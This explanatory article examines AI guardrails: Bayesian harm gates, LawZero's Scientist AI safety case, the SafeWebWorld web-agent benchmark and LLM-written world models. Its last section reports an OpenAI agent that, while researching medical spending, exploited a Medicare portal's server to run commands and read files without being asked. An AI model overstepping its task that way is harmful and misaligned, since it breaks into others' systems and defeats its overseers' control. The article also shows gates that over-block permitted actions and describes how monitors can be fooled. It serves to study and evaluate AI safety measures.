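The gate that knew the list did badly at C = 0.1 because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns compounds to a 93% risk overall. With middling values of α, the gate that used the worst hypothesis it had kept did about as well as the gate that used the simple average, and at some settings it had more explosions and less reward. So in this experiment the extra caution either eliminated most of the reward or brought no consistent benefit.

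The researchers also checked how often the second bound held when the agent chose arms at random and no gate intervened. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms that had a 50% chance of exploding, the bound usually underestimated the danger when α was large. A designer who tuned α by the overall success rate would therefore overlook the failures on dangerous arms, which matter most.

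### If the truth isn't on the list

Both bounds depend on the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. The experiment didn't test this assumption, because the secret list was always one of the 1,024 hypotheses. A true hypothesis gives the right probability to every sequence of observations. If the observations include web pages, emails and news reports, the hypothesis has to be right about nearly everything that affects them, even though the guardrail estimates only the probability of harm. In the paper's simplest setting, it also has to be right about the policy that chose the actions in the data.

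The requirement is still weaker than the one in the collapse argument. Nobody has to know which hypothesis is true, only that the true one is on the list. That hypothesis can also be wrong about anything that affects neither the data nor the harm. If the data are only an agent's button presses and the violation bit, the four-state counter of red-button presses can be a true hypothesis. Recording less makes a true hypothesis easier to write down but gives the gate less evidence.

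The paper uses a coin to show what can happen when the true hypothesis is missing from the list. The coin is fair, but the list contains only two hypotheses, one with too high a chance of heads and the other with a chance too low by the same amount. If those chances are 90% and 10%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

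Now suppose that heads means harm. Sooner or later, tails will lead by three. The posterior probability of the 90% hypothesis is then 1 in 730, so a gate with α = 0.05 drops that hypothesis and estimates the probability of harm as 0.1, although the real probability is 0.5.

The gate uses the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set gives. For any one action, it therefore won't underestimate that probability if at least one hypothesis puts it at or above its true value, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. This condition is much easier to meet than global correctness. But Bengio and colleagues don't prove that it will hold when the set lacks the true hypothesis. They prove that the true hypothesis is likely to stay in the set, and the same isn't true of one that is merely pessimistic. In the coin example, the set included a pessimistic hypothesis at the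 start, and the data removed it.

Designers could keep a pessimistic hypothesis regardless of the data. The gate would then be safe if that hypothesis were a sound over-approximation, like the hand-written model of Windows in the driver check, and its safety would no longer depend on the posteriors. But someone would have to know that the hypothesis was pessimistic enough for every action, and the Bayesian method was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

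The paper lists the need for one completely correct model as an open problem. It suggests that gates might work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk. Another open problem is excessive caution, since some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A gate that kept these hypotheses could block nearly everything, like the strictest DNA screen.

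The gate's number is also hard to calculate. A program that drew 100 hypotheses at random according to their posteriors would have a 37% chance of never drawing the hypothesis that the motor had failed. A neural network could learn to estimate the number instead, but the agent might then learn to exploit the network's errors. The theorem rules out underrated actions only for a gate that calculates its number exactly.

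### Scientist AI

Bengio made the gate part of a larger plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system will first check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block those that are too likely to cause harm. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million.

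The core of the design is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that somebody said something, so that the predictor can learn from what people write without imitating them. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, to avoid giving it an incentive to steer events.

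*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for this design. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), reaches a threshold. On this scale, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts about as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.01, so the system can respond when an unlikely harm becomes much more likely. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

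This gate averages over hypotheses instead of using the worst one in a set. For the flood barrier, it would put the probability of harm at about 0.012, although its designers could compensate with a stricter threshold. The safety case also measures danger by the posterior, so if all the evidence suggests that the motor works, opening the barrier counts as safe even if the motor has failed. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this, and say that their theorems don't show whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

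This guardrail still relies on the assumption about the truth, in a stronger form. At least one model in the system's range must give the right probability to every statement the system can express in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which is very close to global correctness. The paper defends this assumption by pointing out that the range includes computer programs of any length, and that every known scientific model can be written as a program. This makes it more plausible that the range includes a true model, but that model may be extremely long and so have a very small prior probability. The safety case also assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that already operated in the past, so it covers an agent's new action only if the action works in a way that has a precedent.

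The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, a predictor that systematically hides harm. It starts from randomly initialised predictors and groups them by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let K be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most K × R. If R is one in a billion and K is a thousand, the bound is one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example of a mental-health chatbot, the predictor would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

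This argument doesn't cover mistakes that involve no hidden goal. A single wrong belief about a drug could also make the predictor misjudge thousands of conversations. The paper also has to assume that individually acceptable answers don't add up to serious harm.

The theoretical critique *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail can't reliably filter prompts for a more capable AI, and that if the two are equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI.

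There are no test results for these arguments yet. When LawZero released the safety case, it proposed experiments to check the assumptions, as *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains. In late November 2026, LawZero's research list included one experimental paper, on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but no test of the guardrail. Other researchers had already measured the performance of gates for web agents. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

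## Web agents checked by a predictive model

An agent that uses the web can pay a bill, change a password or install a program with a few clicks. Several research groups have trained language models to predict the result of such a click, and some use the predictions to stop dangerous actions. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these predictions lead to the right decision. The paper defines *safety sufficiency* as the requirement that a prediction contain the facts that determine whether the agent may go ahead.

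In their main example, an agent is about to install a software update from an unverified third-party source, which the security rules prohibit. A model predicts that the update will install successfully. That may well be true, but the prediction omits the update's source, the one fact the rule depends on. A gate that checks only the prediction would approve the action.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly distinguishes having enough information for a task from having enough for safety. Two situations can offer an agent the same reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. A model trained to predict rewards, like MuZero's, may therefore leave out that fact.

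### Execute, ask or block

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeWebWorld. Each example gives the model a user's goal, the security rules, a description of what is on the web page and an action the agent proposes. In a single answer, the model must predict what will happen, report the evidence that matters for security, classify the consequence as safe or unsafe, give a risk score and choose one of three decisions:

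- *Execute*, if the rules allow the action without further permission.
- *Ask*, if the user must first clear up who has authority, what they intended or how far a permission extends.
- *Block*, if the rules prohibit the action whatever the user says.

The benchmark counts both ask and block cases as unsafe, so executing either is a miss. A gate that could only execute or block would take a decision away from the user if it blocked the ask cases, and would act without permission if it executed them.

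The unsafe examples come from five families of risk. In prompt injection, a page contains text meant to override the user's instructions. In transaction and permission abuse, the agent pays, subscribes or grants access without authorisation. The other three are malicious downloads and redirects, phishing for passwords or identity details, and leaks of private data. The test set has 480 examples from each family and 600 safe ones. The right decision is to execute in 600 of the 3,000 examples, ask in 409 and block in 1,991. The researchers created 1,627 of the examples themselves and adapted the rest from existing datasets.

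### Results by model

The researchers tested ten models with downloadable weights. WebSynthesis and the three WebWorld models are web world models, trained to predict what websites do. The last two in the table are reasoning models, and the rest are general-purpose language models.

| Model | Unsafe actions executed | Ask cases recognised | Block cases recognised | Evidence reported | Forecasts judged plausible |
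|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 28.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 27.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 28.0% | 92.0% |
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 0.08% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 28.2% | 81.0% |
| WebWorld-8B | 7.0% | 0.5% | 91.5% | 36.9% | 77.7% |
| WebWorld-14B | 3.3% | 12.7% | 95.5% | 36.6% | 73.0% |
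| WebWorld-32B | 5.2% | 40.6% | 82.5% | 38.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 22.8% | 92.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 2.8% | 5.4% | 94.3% | 23.9% | 95.7% |

WebSynthesis executed only two of the 2,400 unsafe actions and approved 598 of the 600 safe ones, which is excellent for a gate that can only allow or block. However, it never used the option to ask, and it blocked all 409 actions that called for a question. Together with the two safe actions it stopped, these made up 41% of the actions the rules didn't prohibit outright. It therefore executed so few unsafe actions partly because it blocked nearly every action that wasn't clearly allowed.

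Qwen3-14B had the opposite fault. It executed no unsafe actions, but it asked the user about 826 actions that it should have blocked. Its miss rate stays at zero only if the user refuses all of them, and a user who gets that many questions may start to click "yes" without reading.

Three commercial models did worse on a smaller set of 300 examples, 240 of them unsafe. GPT-5.6 executed 27 of the unsafe actions, Claude Opus 4.8 executed 31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro executed 10. None recognised more than six of the 41 ask cases. Hu and colleagues don't treat this as a fair ranking, because the companies' services use different settings, and all three models now have successors.

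The test may also be easier than it looks. All ten open models approved at least 598 of the 600 safe actions, which suggests the safe examples are easy to tell from the others. Hu and colleagues found that single words, templates and the family of risk all help predict the right answer, so a model can score well without understanding the rules. One person checked the labels. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often agents fail on live websites, and no agent in the test searched for actions the gate would wrongly approve.

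### What a plausible forecast leaves out

With AI assistance, a reviewer read 3,000 of the forecasts, 300 from each of the ten open models, and judged 86.1% to be plausible, meaning that they described a believable direct consequence of the action. A second person checked 150. Nobody carried out the actions, so a plausible forecast could still be wrong. The plausible share was similar for unsafe actions (86.5%) and safe ones (84.5%), so a forecast's plausibility is almost no help in deciding whether to allow the action.

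In another experiment, two models decided whether to execute, ask or block based on the original context (the goal, rules, page and action), a forecast they had made earlier, or both. The table gives their *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of a model's accuracies on each of the execute, ask and block cases. A gate that blocks everything would score 33%.

| What the model sees | Llama: accuracy | Llama: unsafe actions executed | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: unsafe actions executed |
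|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 90.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Forecast only | 54.3% | 16.0% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 74.7% | 0.8% | 67.1% | 0.0% |

Some loss was inevitable with the forecast alone, since the model no longer had the rules. But Llama also did worse with both the context and the forecast than with the context alone. It recognised 26% of the ask cases with both, compared with 76% without the forecast.

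This gives some support to the narrowing reply, because a gate that can read the rules and the page may not need a forecast at all. The rule against unverified sources also means the gate doesn't have to determine whether a particular update is harmful, although the rule blocks some harmless updates.

SafeWebWorld supports the collapse argument less than the software example suggests. The facts that determined the right answer were already in the context, so the results show that models can fail to use information they have. The collapse argument concerns facts that a model would have to know about the rest of the world, such as whether a verified supplier has itself been hacked, and SafeWebWorld doesn't test those.

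### Better evidence, worse decisions

To address this problem, Hu and colleagues trained two models to report the evidence and measured the results at each stage on a separate set of 1,000 examples.

| Model | Stage | Evidence reported | Ask cases recognised | Block cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 11.2% | 48.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama | After first training | 48.6% | 4.3% | 86.3% |
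| Llama | After final training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen | Original | 16.3% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen | After first training | 56.6% | 19.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen | After final training | 92.7% | 30.0% | 97.8% |

Llama became much better at reporting evidence but stopped asking altogether. Most of the decline in asking came before the final stage. Qwen improved at both, though it still missed 70% of the ask cases, so whether asking declines depends on the model. The evidence score is also crude because it measures how many of a reference answer's words appear in the model's answer, so part of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's phrasing.

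The trained Llama model could still distinguish cases where it should ask from cases where it should block. It scores each option before deciding, and in 93% of random pairs of one ask case and one block case, the scores leaned further towards asking in the ask case. The researchers then fitted a small formula that turns the scores into decisions, without changing the model. This raised Llama's balanced accuracy from 66% to 95%. A formula that combined the scores of both trained models reached 96% on the main test set and executed no unsafe actions.

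These figures are less impressive than they look, because all 141 ask cases in the set of 1,000 came from one family, transaction and permission abuse, which had only 19 block cases. A formula could score well by asking about every payment, without determining who had authorised what. Within the family, the combined formula recognised 98% of the ask cases but only 9% of the block cases.

The best test of whether decisions depend on the decisive fact was also the smallest, with 30 sets of three examples. Within each set, the researchers changed only the rule, or only the statement of what the user had authorised, so that the right answer went from execute to ask to block. The original Llama model got all three right in 22 of the 30 sets (73%). After training, the average fell to 13%. The combined formula, which did best on the main test set, was among the worst on this test, at 9%.

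### World models written by language models

A gate could instead use an explicit world model, with states, actions and probabilities that people can inspect. Each new situation would need its own world model, which a language model could write quickly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five language models write such models from written descriptions of situations. The required format is like a Markov decision process, but with several players who may each see only part of the state.

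The researchers wrote a reference model for each of nine simple games. Each language model tried to model each game three times, for a total of 135 attempts. Of these, 134 passed mechanical checks that they were well formed, such as that they ran and that their probabilities added up to one, but only 28 of those 134 matched the reference.

| Language model | Matches with the reference, out of 27 |
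|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 |

In the games, the language models more often added things than left them out. One game has two possible bids, and its instructions rule out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 used four and produced a model with 101 states. An automatic checklist of required and forbidden content passed all 135 attempts, so it didn't catch the extra bids. In a separate set of open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left things out. On average, their versions contained 21% to 38% of the expected features.

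Djaffal and colleagues point out that a planner calculates safety quantities, such as whether people can undo an action and which outcomes they can still reach, from the world model and not from the situation itself. An element that exists only in the model can therefore change the answer even if every calculation is correct. Suppose two delivery robots bid for the use of a narrow bridge, each choosing a bid at random, and a tie sends both onto it at once. With two possible bids, they tie half the time. If the model includes two extra bids that don't exist, it puts the probability at a quarter. A gate that blocks anything above 0.3 would then let the robots proceed when it should have stopped them.

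A missing element can be just as bad. If a hospital has one dose of a drug left and the model omits a second patient who needs it, the model will predict no harm from giving the dose to the first.

The language models' choices also varied with details that may not matter. When the researchers changed only the country in one workplace scenario, Llama produced a world of eight states for India, with two steps from evidence to action, and a chain of 16 states for the United States. Djaffal and colleagues haven't yet established whether such changes are justified, but any gate that counted reachable outcomes would give different results in the two cases.

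A model that doesn't match the reference may still be useful for safety. The comparison covers only three steps ahead and penalises harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two. As with value equivalence, a model that is wrong about much of a game may still give the right violation probability. The researchers didn't measure how many of the 106 mismatched models would have led to a wrong safety decision. They did show that a designer can't learn this from mechanical checks, which nearly every model passed.

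### The Medicare portal

SafeWebWorld supplies the action and requires a decision. In practice, an agent finds its own actions, including some that nobody had in mind when setting the task. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during training and evaluation.

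The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, based on documents that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed the server's files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

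AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, as saying, "It wasn't asked to." OpenAI also said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. As with the operators who turned down the cooling at Three Mile Island, the action was not part of the purpose people had in mind.

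The incident supports the first step of the collapse argument, that people can't list in advance what an open-ended agent will do. It doesn't test gates, because this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but it suggests what information a gate would have needed. Sending a request to a public web page is normally harmless, and this request was dangerous because of a flaw in the server that the Australian government didn't know about. A gate would have needed information about the flaw to predict the server's response, but it could have blocked the request without that information if it blocked every attempt to run commands on someone else's server and could recognise the request as such an attempt.
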